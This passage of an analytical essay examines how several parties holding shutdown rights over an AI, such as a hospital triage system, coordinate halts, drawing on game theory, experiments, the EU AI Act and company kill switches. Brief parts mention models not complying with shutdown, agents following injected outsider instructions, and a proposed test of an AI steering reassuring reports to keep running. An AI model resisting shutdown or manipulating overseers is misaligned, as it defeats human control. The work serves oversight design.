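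Suppose a halt is worth X = 10 to each of two holders, and both must press. Their costs are almost the same, but each knows only its own cost. Whatever that cost is, the other's is equally likely to be slightly higher or slightly lower. Suppose each holder presses if its own cost is below some cutoff. A holder whose cost c is exactly at the cutoff sees an even chance that the other will press, so pressing is worth

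½ × X − c.

This holder must be indifferent between pressing and staying silent, so c = X/2. The holders therefore press only if X > 2c. A halt with a cost between 5 and 10 would benefit both holders, but neither presses.

If the holders reason carefully, they will rule out every other strategy. A holder with a cost above 10 never presses. A holder with a cost of exactly 10 therefore knows there is at least an even chance that the other won't press, so pressing is worth at most 5 − 10 = −5. Holders with costs slightly below 10 can see this and won't press either, so those with slightly lower costs won't press, and so on down to 5. In the other direction, a holder with a cost below zero always presses, so holders with costs slightly above zero press too, and so on up to 5.

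The cutoff stays at 5 no matter how small the difference in costs is. Morris and Shin use Douglas Hofstadter's term "reverberant doubt" for the way a small doubt about the other person grows as each considers the other's doubts.

More holders make the loss worse. Morris and Shin showed that a player at the cutoff considers every number of other contributors equally likely. If all n holders must press, a holder at the cutoff therefore puts the chance that the other n − 1 will press at 1/n, so a halt requires X > nc. The last two columns assume the cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and X.

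| Holders who must all press | Condition for a halt | Worthwhile halts lost | Share of their total benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | X > 2c | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | X > 3c | 67% | 44% |
| 5 | X > 5c | 80% | 64% |

The formula doesn't carry over to smaller quorums, because a holder can then benefit from a halt without pressing.

The upward half of the argument for this gloomy result relies on an optimistic assumption that some holders will press whatever the others do. Under the unanimous-halt rule, a lone press achieves nothing, so only a holder who benefits from the act of pressing itself would do this. A law that punished holders for staying silent about a known danger could create such holders. If everyone knows that a failed press always leaves a holder worse off than silence, it remains an equilibrium for all holders to stay silent, however valuable the halt is.

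Doubts about the evidence can add to the loss. *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games* (2023) finds that more players choose an action with a constant payoff when the quality of their information is ambiguous. Under the unanimous-halt rule, that action is staying silent. An error report from an untested monitoring tool might therefore make a joint halt less likely, even if the report is correct.

*Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* describes an objection to the whole approach, which is that interaction often generates public information, such as market prices, that people can use to coordinate. In the emergency department, people could use waiting times on a shared screen in the same way.

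### What a lone holder still needs to know

A rule that lets any one holder halt the system avoids the coordination problem, because a press works whatever the others do. A holder who gains X from a halt and loses c can secure X − c alone, so worthwhile halts are not lost when X is between c and 2c. She needs to know only that her switch works and that X exceeds c.

A holder may still leave pressing to somebody else, so mistaken beliefs about the other holders matter. In the earlier volunteer's dilemma, each of two holders pressed 80% of the time, and nobody pressed 4% of the time. Suppose the hospital believes it is in that situation, but the regulator doesn't know that it can order a halt. The hospital still presses only 80% of the time, so a faulty AI stays on 20% of the time. If the hospital knew that the regulator wouldn't press, it would always press.

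### Rules that require less knowledge

When a halt requires every holder to press, the easiest way to make it work is to reduce what a holder loses by pressing alone. A contract could keep each press secret and free of charge until all the others have pressed. A holder who wants the halt then loses nothing by pressing, whatever she believes about the others. This won't fully protect her if her decision leaks and customers or colleagues blame her for it.

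The holders could also press in turn, with every press visible and binding. If the developer presses first, the hospital can see that its own press will complete the halt, so it presses if it would gain more than it would lose. The developer can predict this, and has no reason to hold back, as long as it knows roughly what the hospital gains and that the hospital will see the first press.

#### Public signals

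Public reports affect a joint decision more than their content alone would justify, because each holder also learns what the other has read. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) gives formulas for this effect. Suppose a joint halt is worth 1 to each holder, a public report estimates the cost of pressing with a standard error of 0.2, and each holder has a private estimate with a standard error of 0.1. If the report puts the cost at 0.4, the formulas imply that a holder presses when her best overall estimate is below about 0.73. If the report puts it at 0.6, she presses only when her estimate is below about 0.27. Her overall estimate already takes the report into account, so the difference between the two thresholds comes entirely from what she infers from the report about the other holder.

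A more accurate report would not guarantee a halt. If its standard error were also 0.1, there could again be one equilibrium in which both holders press and another in which neither does. The holders would then need to agree in advance to press if they see a certain kind of report.

The parties could also tell each other what they have seen. Morris and Shin found that honest talk can lead to the best joint decision unless each player benefits when the other acts alone. Under the unanimous-halt rule, a lone press doesn't stop the AI, so the parties usually have little reason to lie. But a developer might encourage the hospital to press and then stay silent if the hospital would get the blame.

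#### Automatic triggers and deadlines

The holders could agree that the triage AI will pause automatically whenever nurses overrule more than 5% of its rankings in an hour. Then they don't have to predict what would make another holder stop the system, but they must know that the monitor works. The AI also won't pause automatically for faults that nurses don't notice.

Another option is to treat silence as consent. Any holder can give notice of a halt, and the AI stops after a day unless another holder objects. In the earlier example of three holders who are sometimes unreachable, the chance that a halt wanted by all three fails would drop from 27.1% to 0.1%, because only one of them has to be reachable.

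The deadline disadvantages holders who want the AI to keep running, since any who can't respond in time lose their veto. It also brings back the volunteer's dilemma, because the burden of giving notice falls on whoever does it. A day is too long to wait when an AI is misranking emergency patients, so the holders would need a faster rule for pauses.

#### Mechanisms that work whatever the parties believe

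In *Robust Mechanism Design* (2005), Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris studied which rules a designer can implement regardless of what the parties believe about one another. In a large class of cases, these are the rules under which no party would regret reporting honestly, even after learning everyone else's information.

A fixed fee meets this test. Suppose the hospital can buy the developer's consent to a halt for 0.5. The hospital offers the fee if the AI costs it more than 0.5, and the developer accepts if the AI earns it less than 0.5. Neither needs to guess the other's value. However, if the AI costs the hospital 0.9 and earns the developer 0.6, the developer refuses even though a halt would be worthwhile. If both values are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the fixed fee achieves 75% of the possible benefit, compared with 84% for the best bargaining procedure without a subsidy.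 But that procedure requires each side to know how likely the other's possible values are. Losing nine percentage points seems reasonable for a rule that works when the holders barely know each other.

#### Whether the holders understand the rule

Even a robust mechanism can fail if the people using it don't understand it. *Strategically Analogous Mechanisms* (Feffer and Tokarski, 2026) models a person's understanding as the payoff comparisons she is aware of and what she knows about others' awareness. The paper examines when people who understand one mechanism can apply that understanding to another.

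Their first theorem covers two mechanisms that differ only in the names of the actions. Suppose an equilibrium of one is common knowledge. The matching equilibrium of the other becomes common knowledge once somebody publicly explains which actions correspond and everyone is known to reason accordingly, even if nobody explains the equilibrium itself.

A rule that lets an AI run until one holder objects could be equivalent to a rule that lets it run only if every holder signs, since staying silent under the first matches signing under the second. But this holds only if acting is no more burdensome than doing nothing. Otherwise, the burden falls on holders who object under the first rule and on holders who sign under the second, so holders who know one rule well could misjudge the other.

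Feffer and Tokarski also prove a version for mechanisms with different stakes, provided that matching payoffs differ only by a scale factor and a constant. Holders who have practised a joint halt on a small system may therefore be able to apply what they learned to a larger one with the same quorum. If the quorum changes from two out of three to three out of three, no relabelling of the actions makes the two rules match, so the holders would have to learn again when a press is worthwhile.

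## Experiments with people and with AI models

Laboratory experiments can show whether people vote, volunteer and coordinate as the theory predicts. In experiments with human participants, the stakes are small sums of money and nobody has to halt an AI. In most experiments with AI models, the models make the kind of decision that a holder of shutdown or veto rights would make, and nobody can switch the models off. Applying the results to the triage AI is therefore an extrapolation.

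### Voting when one person can block

Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016), in *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, ran 48 sessions at the University of Bonn, each with 18 students. In every round, a computer secretly chose a blue or a red jar with equal probability and showed each student one ball from it. In the main version, 70% of the balls in each jar matched its colour. The students then voted in groups of nine without talking. Each student earned 100 points if the group named the right jar and 10 if it didn't.

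Under plain unanimity, the group chose blue only if all nine students voted for it. Both rules that give every holder a veto work the same way. Blue stands for halting the AI under the unanimous-halt rule, and for letting it run under the any-one-can-halt rule.

Bouton and colleagues compared unanimity with a simple majority and with a majority rule that had a separate veto button. Because the veto was separate, students could vote against blue without blocking it. In another version, red balls made up 30% of the red jar and only 1% of the blue one, so one red ball among the nine was reason enough to choose red. The table shows how often groups chose the wrong jar in the last 25 of 50 rounds.

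| Rule for a group of nine | Mistakes, ordinary signals | Predicted | Mistakes, rare warning | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 38.3% | 34.0% | 10.0% | 6.3% |
| Majority with a separate veto | 12.7% | 9.9% | 13.3% | 6.3% |
| Simple majority | 12.3% | 9.9% | 29.3% | 24.2% |

With ordinary signals, groups made about three times as many mistakes under unanimity as under the other rules. If every student had followed their own ball, the error rate under unanimity would have been even higher, at 48%, because a blue jar produces nine blue balls only 4% of the time. Many students evidently saw the problem, since those with a red ball blocked blue only 47% of the time. In equilibrium, they would have done so 23% of the time.

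These figures also bear on the reverse form of the unilateralist's curse. If the students had allowed perfectly for one another's judgement, their error rate would have fallen from 48% to 34%. They achieved about two-thirds of that reduction. Switching to majority voting helped far more, as the theory predicts. The students also had 25 rounds of practice with feedback, which few holders of an off switch will get.

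When the warning was rare, unanimity did better than a simple majority, because a majority often outvoted the only students who had seen a red ball. A rule that lets any one party halt the system therefore suits warnings that almost never occur when the system is sound, such as a confirmed case of the triage AI ranking a cardiac arrest as minor. For vaguer evidence, such as a rise in complaints, the experiment supports majority rule.

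Experiments have not supported Feddersen and Pesendorfer's more surprising prediction, that requiring unanimity may convict more innocent defendants. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule. Likewise, the Bonn students almost never chose blue when most of the nine balls were red, although the equilibrium predicted that they would do so in 10 to 20% of such cases. When five balls were blue, they chose blue only 4% of the time, compared with a prediction of more than 30%. The unanimous-halt rule may therefore cause fewer needless halts than the theory implies and leave more faulty systems running.

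Off switches could also use a separate veto button. Each holder would have one button to register a concern and another to stop the AI at once, and a majority of concerns would also stop it. With ordinary signals, 91% of the students never used the veto in the later rounds, and their groups did almost as well as groups without a veto. But the students all wanted the same thing, so the experiment did not include members with a private interest in the status quo. Bouton and colleagues argue from earlier theoretical work that a few such members would not change the ranking of the two rules with a veto.

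The students also could not talk to each other. Bouton and colleagues describe an experiment by Goeree and Yariv (2011) in which discussion before the vote made the choice of voting rule matter much less, even where theory predicted no such effect. This supports letting holders pool their evidence, at least when they share a goal.

### Bargaining with a veto holder

Holders who want different things have to bargain. In *Veto power in committees*, Kagel, Sung and Winter (2010) studied committees in which one member could block any decision but could not impose one. These committees took longer to decide and reached less consensus than committees where no one had a veto. The members without a veto were much more willing to compromise than the member who had one.

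The veto also made the right to propose a deal much more valuable. In Sung (2007), *Dissertation abstract*, committees divided a sum of money that shrank after each failed vote, by 50% in urgent cases and by 5% in others. Sung suggests limiting veto players' right to make proposals.

In the emergency department, a developer whose consent is necessary for a restriction should therefore not also draft its terms. The hospital or a neutral party could draft them instead. The analogy is weaker for delay, because a failed vote in the experiment shrank the sum for the whole committee, including the veto player. While the parties with rights over the triage AI argue, patients bear much of the harm and the developer may keep earning money.

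### Volunteering in small and large groups

The theory of the volunteer's dilemma predicts that in larger groups, each member volunteers less often and the group is more likely to end up with no volunteer. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) tested this with groups of 2 to 12 people over 20 rounds. Members of larger groups did volunteer less often, but groups without a volunteer became rarer as size increased, contrary to the theory.

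Kopányi-Peuker had 648 people play the game once. If anyone in a group volunteered, every member received €10, and each volunteer paid €5 or €8. The predictions in the table come from the earlier equilibrium formula for holders who all behave alike.

| Group size | Cost of volunteering | People who volunteered (predicted) | Groups with a volunteer (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | €5 | 31% (29%) | 67% (65%) |
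| 3 | €8 | 20% (11%) | 41% (28%) |
| 15 | €5 | 20% (5%) | 100% (52%) |
| 15 | €8 | 11% (2%) | 100% (21%) |

There were only six groups of 15 at each cost, but the single groups of 39 and about 100 all had volunteers too. About a fifth of the people in these larger groups volunteered, whereas the theory predicts at most 2%.

That is reassuring for large groups, but an off switch will usually have only a few holders. The developer, the hospital and the regulator make three, and in groups of that size, a third had no volunteer at the lower cost and 59% had none at the higher one. Reducing what holders lose by pressing the switch, for example by protecting them from claims for lost revenue, would probably help more than adding a fourth holder, who might press it by mistake.

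When some holders lose more by pressing than others, the holder who loses most presses most often in equilibrium. People don't seem to behave that way. Kopányi-Peuker reports that in Healy and Pate's (2018) study of unequal costs, people volunteered less often the more it cost them. A contract that names a first responder should therefore name the holder who loses least by pressing, provided that holder can also see the fault.

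Time pressure leads people to volunteer, but often late. Kopányi-Peuker also describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues (2017) in which any member of a three-person group could make an investment that benefited them all, within two minutes. About 84% of the groups succeeded, but in about two-thirds of those, nobody acted until the last moment. There is no such deadline when a triage AI is faulty, and waiting harms patients. Holders could agree on a time limit, but it should be short, because the experiment suggests that they would use most of it.

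A quorum of more than one requires several volunteers. Murnighan and colleagues (1993) gave students hypothetical scenarios and found that more of them offered to help as the number of volunteers needed went up. This is encouraging for quorum rules, but the students knew no money was at stake.

#### Why mistakes help volunteers and hurt voters

The results of the jury and volunteer experiments depart from the theory for a similar reason. Both *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* and Goeree and colleagues explain their results with a *quantal response equilibrium*, in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes the worse one, and expect others to do the same. The human in *The Off-Switch Game* makes errors in much the same way.

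If one person's action is enough to decide the outcome, such noise makes that action more likely in a large group. The extra action is useful in a volunteer's dilemma but harmful in a vote where anyone can block. Students in the Bonn experiment who had seen a blue ball still blocked blue 7.8% of the time under unanimity. If nine people had all seen blue balls and each independently blocked blue at that rate, at least one would block it 52% of the time.

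When any one holder can halt the AI, both effects make a halt more likely. Holders who sometimes press for no good reason will stop a faulty AI more often than the volunteer's dilemma predicts, but they will also stop a sound one more often.

#### Common knowledge

A joint halt is harder to arrange because a holder who uses the shutdown right alone may lose by doing so. Thomas, DeScioli, Haque and Pinker (2014) let people choose between working alone for a guaranteed profit and working with a partner for a larger one, which they would get only if the partner made the same choice. More people chose to work together when a loudspeaker had announced the payoffs to both partners than when a messenger had told both or each had found out separately.

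This result agrees with the theory and supports announcing a fault on a call with every holder present rather than in separate emails. The experiment did not test Rubinstein's stronger claim that even a long chain of confirmations is no substitute for a shared announcement.

### AI models in the role of holders

A hospital or a regulator could let an AI monitor decide when to press its shutdown switch. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 AI models, all released by the end of 2025, in games between two parties. Their 1,535 scenarios turn known AI risks into standard games. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival makes the same choice. The two sides could not communicate, and in the main results the same model chose for both.

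The models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff 61% of the time. The results varied with the game:

- In Stag Hunt, both sides do best by taking a risk together, but a side that takes it alone does worst. A halt that needs both holders to press has this structure. The models succeeded 57% of the time, with individual models ranging from 20% to 85%.
- In Chicken, each side wants the other to give way, and disaster follows if neither does. This is close to a volunteer's dilemma with two holders. The models succeeded 77% of the time.
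- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both lose if both defect. The models cooperated 47% of the time, from 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

The model a holder chooses as its monitor could matter as much as the halting rule. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, the success rate was 6 percentage points lower on average, with most of the drop occurring among the most cooperative models.

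The wording of a scenario affected the models' choices too. When the story also stated the payoffs as numbers, the models reached the best joint outcome 10.6 percentage points less often in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. When they saw only the numbers, they defected in about 91% of Prisoner's Dilemmas. Mechanism designers rely on exact payments to encourage honesty and cooperation, but reading those payments might make an AI monitor more selfish.

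In games where the two sides only had to pick the same option, shuffling the order of the options lowered the success rate by 10.5 points. Some of the models' apparent agreement had come from picking whichever option was listed first. Two monitors that detect the same fault may therefore fail to agree if one's menu begins with "pause" and the other's begins with "restrict".

#### What added rules change

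Cobben and colleagues also told six models that an extra rule applied, such as a trusted mediator, a binding contract, a penalty for breaking an agreement, a side payment or a chance to exchange messages. Without an extra rule, the models reached the best joint outcome 62% of the time. A mediator who privately recommends an action to each side raised this by 31 points, while binding contracts raised it by only 3. The mediator's success fits the theoretical result that someone who informs both players in the same way can help them coordinate. The rules existed only as text in the scenario, so the experiment measures how models respond to a description of an institution, not how well a real one would work.

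In Chicken, two of the rules backfired. Collisions, in which neither side gave way, rose from 6% to 38% with contracts and to 26% with messages. Models that learned the other side would give way often decided not to give way themselves.

An agreement about who presses first could fail in the same way. If the contract for the triage AI includes the words "the other party will normally halt the system", and the hospital's and the regulator's monitors both read them, each may leave the job to the other. Naming a first responder and setting a deadline for the second, as suggested earlier, would avoid this.

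#### Six evaluators with a veto each

Vetoes can also stop AI evaluators from approving anything. In *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026), six evaluators judged six designs for a protocol that keeps computers in agreement even if some are faulty or hostile. Three ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three on GPT-4, and each had its own speciality, such as efficiency, simplicity or formal proof. All six designs met the study's basic requirements.

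| Rule | Designs accepted, out of six |
|---|---|
| Every evaluator has a veto | 0 |
| Average score must reach 0.6 | 6 |
| Rule that the evaluators designed | 2 |
| The same rule after one revision | 3 |

The deadlock resembles the theoretical result that a group seldom leaves the status quo if every member can veto a change. But the deadlock came from a single run, and the evaluators' instructions made conflict likely by giving each a different standard. Accepting more designs isn't necessarily better, since averaging the scores may have overridden a correct objection.

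The most useful part for shared off switches is the rule the evaluators designed for themselves. An objection counted only if it named a specific technical defect that others could check, and a design could not pass until its critics had withdrawn such objections or accepted an answer to them. A contract could apply the same rule to a holder who refuses to restart the triage AI after a pause. The rule would be a poor condition for pausing, because a nurse may notice something is wrong before anyone can identify the problem.

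### Whose order an AI follows

When several parties hold shutdown rights over an AI, one may tell it to stop while another tells it to continue. Developers commonly train models to handle conflicting instructions with an *instruction hierarchy*, which gives more weight to more trusted sources. A halting rule instead depends on how many holders order a stop. Suppose the hospital tells the triage AI to stop and the developer, which ranks higher, tells it to continue. An AI that follows the hierarchy would continue. Under the any-one-can-halt rule it should stop, and under a quorum of two it should wait to hear from the regulator. Stop orders would therefore need a separate rule from the ranking used for ordinary requests.

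A model must also distinguish a rights holder's order from an outsider's. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* describes a study in which Zhan and colleagues tested 30 AI agents on 1,054 cases where material the agent read while working contained an outsider's instruction. An agent based on GPT-4 followed the outsider's instruction in roughly a quarter of the cases. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the figure is a poor guide to current agents.

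The number of holders who must agree to a halt affects how easily an outsider can forge one. Suppose an outsider has a 25% chance of successfully imitating each of three holders, independently. The chance of a forged halt is then 58% if any one holder can halt the AI, 16% if two must agree and 1.6% if all three must. In practice, an agent that accepts one forged message will probably accept the next, so the chances when two or three must agree would be higher than this. Verifying each order outside the model, as with the signed licences for AI chips, would be a better defence than relying on the model's judgement.

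In experiments on shutdown by a single user, some AI models did not always comply, so designers can't assume that models will obey several parties with shutdown or veto rights.

### Testing the theory on an AI with several holders

The experiments so far put people or models in the role of holders, or set a legitimate instruction against one from an outsider. They do not settle the central prediction about the AI, that its reason to defer depends on how the holders' presses combine. The earlier game with a developer and a hospital could be used to test this.

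An experimenter would give a model the same probabilities and payoffs, tell it to maximise the two holders' combined payoff, and let it act, wait or switch itself off. In theory, the model should act under the any-one-can-halt rule and wait under the unanimous-halt rule. If it waited under both, its training to defer would seem to outweigh the payoffs, much as in Nayebi's design with ranked objectives. If it acted under both, the gain from waiting under the unanimous-halt rule, only 0.18, may have been too small to affect its choice. The experimenter could check this by raising the loss from a bad action.

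Cobben and colleagues' results are a reason to run such a test both as a realistic hospital story and as a game with only numbers. A model that waits in the story but not in the numbers-only game has probably learned what an obedient assistant does in a hospital, and might not defer in an unfamiliar setting.

Another test could check whether a model counts calls to halt correctly. Three verified holders would send the same set of messages in different orders under a quorum of two, with one holder sometimes withdrawing a call. If the model applies the rule rather than following the most recent speaker, it will give the same answer whenever the same calls are in force. This is worth checking because models are sensitive to the order of options.

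It would be harder to test whether an AI concentrates its persuasion on the holder whose refusal would keep it running. An experimenter could give a model a legitimate reason to report to all three holders, vary the halting rule, and compare the reports each holder receives. If all three must agree to halt it, an AI that acts to keep itself running should send its most reassuring reports to the most sympathetic holder. If the reports stayed the same under every rule, that would count against the prediction, at least for that model and task.

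## Who can halt deployed AI systems, and who knows it

The rule for halting an AI system already in use is whatever results from laws, company procedures and software controls that different people wrote for different purposes. In an experiment, the experimenter can choose the rule before the test begins.

Parties other than the developer, the hospital and the regulator may be able to halt the triage AI. If the developer built it on a general-purpose model rented from another company, that company (the *model provider*) can halt triage by refusing its requests. The hospital may never have dealt with the model provider.

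### Powers under EU law

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market is a provider, and an organisation that uses the system is a deployer. For the triage AI, the developer is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. The Act lists emergency patient triage among its high-risk uses.

Under the stop-button requirement in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply a high-risk system in a form that lets its overseers ignore or override its output, or halt it in a safe state. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to appoint those overseers and ensure they have the necessary competence, training and authority. A nurse who needs a manager's permission to press the stop button would probably lack that authority.

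The Act also requires a deployer to suspend use of a system if it has reason to think the system may present a risk, even when staff follow the instructions. The deployer must promptly inform the market authority and the provider or distributor. The European Commission's *Article 20* requires a provider to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall its system if it has reason to think the system breaks the Act's rules. The provider must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers.

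These duties weaken the incentive to leave a halt to somebody else, because one party's action doesn't excuse the other's silence. In the earlier volunteer's dilemma with two holders and a cost of 0.2 for pressing, both holders failed to press 4% of the time. If each also expected to lose 0.1 for staying silent, this would fall to 1%. An expected penalty above 0.2 would make both press every time. However, each duty begins only when a party has reason to suspect a problem, so a party that would rather keep the system running may prefer not to look for one.

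Neither duty applies yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* and *Article 20*, both start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, the same date as the stop-button requirement, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems under Annex I. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* attributes the delay to an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026. According to EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the rules also do not automatically cover high-risk systems that were on the market before the rules began to apply. A hospital that installs its triage AI in 2026 may therefore never gain a right to a stop button under the Act.

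#### Where the Act requires two people or a judge

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, so one refusal is enough to prevent action. If each reviewer independently accepts 10% of false matches and rejects 10% of true ones, the pair accepts 1% of false matches and rejects 19% of true ones. The rule covers acting on the system's output, so neither reviewer can use it to shut the system down. It has an exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum where a second check would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

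Police who use such a system on recorded material to search for a particular suspect generally need authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority. They may start the search first and request authorisation up to 48 hours later. If the judge or authority refuses, the police must stop at once and delete the personal data linked to the search.

#### Market authorities and the Commission

JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* reports that national market surveillance authorities will carry out most investigations and enforcement under the Act. They can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system that presents a risk. The European Commission has exclusive jurisdiction over general-purpose models and exercises it through its AI Office. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the July amendments expanded the office's enforcement role.

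The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict a general-purpose model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The AI Office can open a structured dialogue first. If the provider of a model that poses systemic risk then offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter. The Commission may request risk-reducing measures only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. The condition for requesting a withdrawal is vaguer, even though withdrawal is more drastic, because the request need only be "necessary and appropriate".

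*The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (Goryachev, 2026) points out that this power has applied since 2 August 2026. The Commission can therefore already ask for the model underneath the triage AI to be withdrawn, more than a year before the Act requires a stop button in the emergency department. Like the health regulator in the hospital example, the Commission has no switch of its own. A withdrawal could affect every EU hospital whose software relies on the model, including those where it works well.

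### The American bill

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. It is not law, and PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* showed it in committee in late October, with 12 cosponsors and no recorded vote. The details here come from the sponsor's draft of 13 July.

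The draft covers companies that sell access to an AI system and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The system must also have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. The Secretary could update these definitions by rule. The model provider might qualify, but the hospital would not.

A covered company would have to be able to stop its model from answering, cut off users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. Grounds for suspending an account would include a breach of the company's terms of service identified by either the company or the Secretary. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring graded measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one capability, or moving whatever depends on the system to a backup or an earlier version.

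The power to give emergency orders depends on a "covered incident", which must already have occurred. Any of the following would count if it happened outside structured testing:

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system behaves in a way that its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
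- the system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the draft calls a loss of control.

The last item is broad enough to cover many ordinary malfunctions. If a court read it narrowly, the Secretary could not act against a triage AI that ranked heart attacks as minor until the AI had killed ten people.

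The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither could block an order. The company could not delay one either. It would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and if the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. A company that asked at the last moment could therefore wait a week with its system off. It could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The draft sets no expiry date for an order.

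A company that ignored an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. That is about 15 times the daily revenue of a company earning $500 million a year from its AI, but only a seventh of the daily revenue of one earning $50 billion. The largest companies could find it cheaper to pay the fine and keep their AI running, unless the Attorney General obtained a court order against them.

Under the bill, deployers would have no say in an order. The company would have to tell users about the order after it was issued, where practicable, and explain how it might affect them. A hospital might not learn that its triage AI was being shut off until after it had stopped. The Secretary would consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the general rules, but an individual order need only be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

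### Controls that companies have built

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a procedure for pausing the company's own AI agents. An automated monitor pages the safety, security and research teams if it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the teams can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

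The procedure puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the agent to keep running, but the default is still to run. That would change if OpenAI achieved fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems, a goal it states in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

The published procedure doesn't specify which of the three teams should respond first, so each could wait for another. The 30-minute deadline helps, but in the volunteering experiment with a two-minute limit, most successful groups waited until the last moment. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a concern, so with the deadline added, an agent could run for an hour before anyone has to pause it. Goryachev notes that OpenAI hasn't published the total time from alert to stopped agent.

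The procedure covers evaluations and reinforcement learning in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the more capable Astra models, it covers all tool use in OpenAI's research. Decisions to release a model instead fall under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in which a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The experts who assess the danger therefore can't block a release themselves.

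#### Stopping a customer's agent

OpenAI can also stop an agent that a customer runs on its models. OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that checks whether an agent is following the user's instructions in high-stakes situations, such as transferring sensitive data. Whether the system can stop the agent depends on how the customer's software connects to the model.

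| Connection to a covered model | Does this system monitor it? | Can it stop the agent automatically? |
|---|---|---|
| Responses API, with stored reasoning, WebSockets or OpenAI's compaction | Yes | Yes |
| Responses API, with none of these | Yes | No, but it can send alerts |
| Chat Completions API | No | No |

A developer who chose a connection method for convenience may have unintentionally decided whether the model provider can stop the agent automatically. The customer has no general way to resume a stopped conversation. The automatic checks can flag an agent that did nothing wrong, which can end a legitimate task. Because the checks run while the agent works, the agent may also complete a harmful action before the system stops it.

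Customers can buy their own shutdown switches. Axios describes Agent Kill Switch, made by Salesforce's MuleSoft, which lets an operator halt a single request, session or agent, or a whole company account, and also blocks the credentials the agent needs. Such a switch covers only the customer's own use of a model, so Goryachev recommends that customers establish, before signing a contract, which shutdown decisions belong to the vendor.

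### Several layers without a common design

At least six parties could now have some means of stopping the triage AI service: the hospital, the supplier of its patient-records software, the developer, the model provider, a national authority and the Commission. In general, none needs another's consent to do so.

| Holder | What it can stop | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer of a high-risk system, EU | Its own use | Can already stop; duty to suspend starts in 2027 or 2028 |
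| Provider of a high-risk system, EU | The system for its customers | Can already stop; duty to correct, withdraw, disable or recall starts in 2027 or 2028 |
| European Commission | A general-purpose model on the EU market, through its provider | Power in force since August 2026 |
| US Secretary of Homeland Security | A large commercial AI system, through the company | Bill in committee when last reported |
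| OpenAI as model provider | A customer's conversation with a model | In use for some connections |
| Customer with Agent Kill Switch | A request, session, agent or account | Commercial product |

In each case, the system runs until somebody stops it. Together, these powers let any one of the parties holding them halt the system, although nobody chose that rule for the system as a whole. The EU's notification duties come closest to a common design because they connect the deployer, the provider and the authorities, but they don't specify how many parties should agree before a halt or who decides on a restart.

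If each of the six parties independently had a 2% chance of mistakenly stopping the triage AI in a given month, the chance of at least one mistaken stop that month would be about 11%. These stops would range from the model provider blocking a single conversation to a withdrawal across the EU.

Restarting the AI is harder than stopping it, because every party that has blocked it must lift its block unless the developer finds a way around that block. If the hospital and the model provider both stop the AI over the same fault, the hospital can't restart it alone. Requiring both to lift their blocks is a sensible safeguard if they have found different problems. But if the provider acted only because of the hospital's report, it may keep the service off after the hospital has fixed the fault.

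*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes similar layers within the software. Authority passes from a human user through the deploying organisation to a main agent, its sub-agents and finally the tools they use. An organisation's policy can prohibit what a user requests, and a user may lack permission to use a tool that the organisation has connected. Surapani and colleagues want the software to check each action against these limits when the agent attempts it. This would block every action by default, whereas a stop button acts on a system that is already running.

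The five layers do not include the model provider or a regulator, though either may be able to stop the agent. This is another reason to keep stop orders separate from the ranking of ordinary instructions.

### What the holders know in practice

Because any one holder can usually act alone, the first two of the six knowledge claims set out earlier matter most. They concern who has a switch and whether it works.

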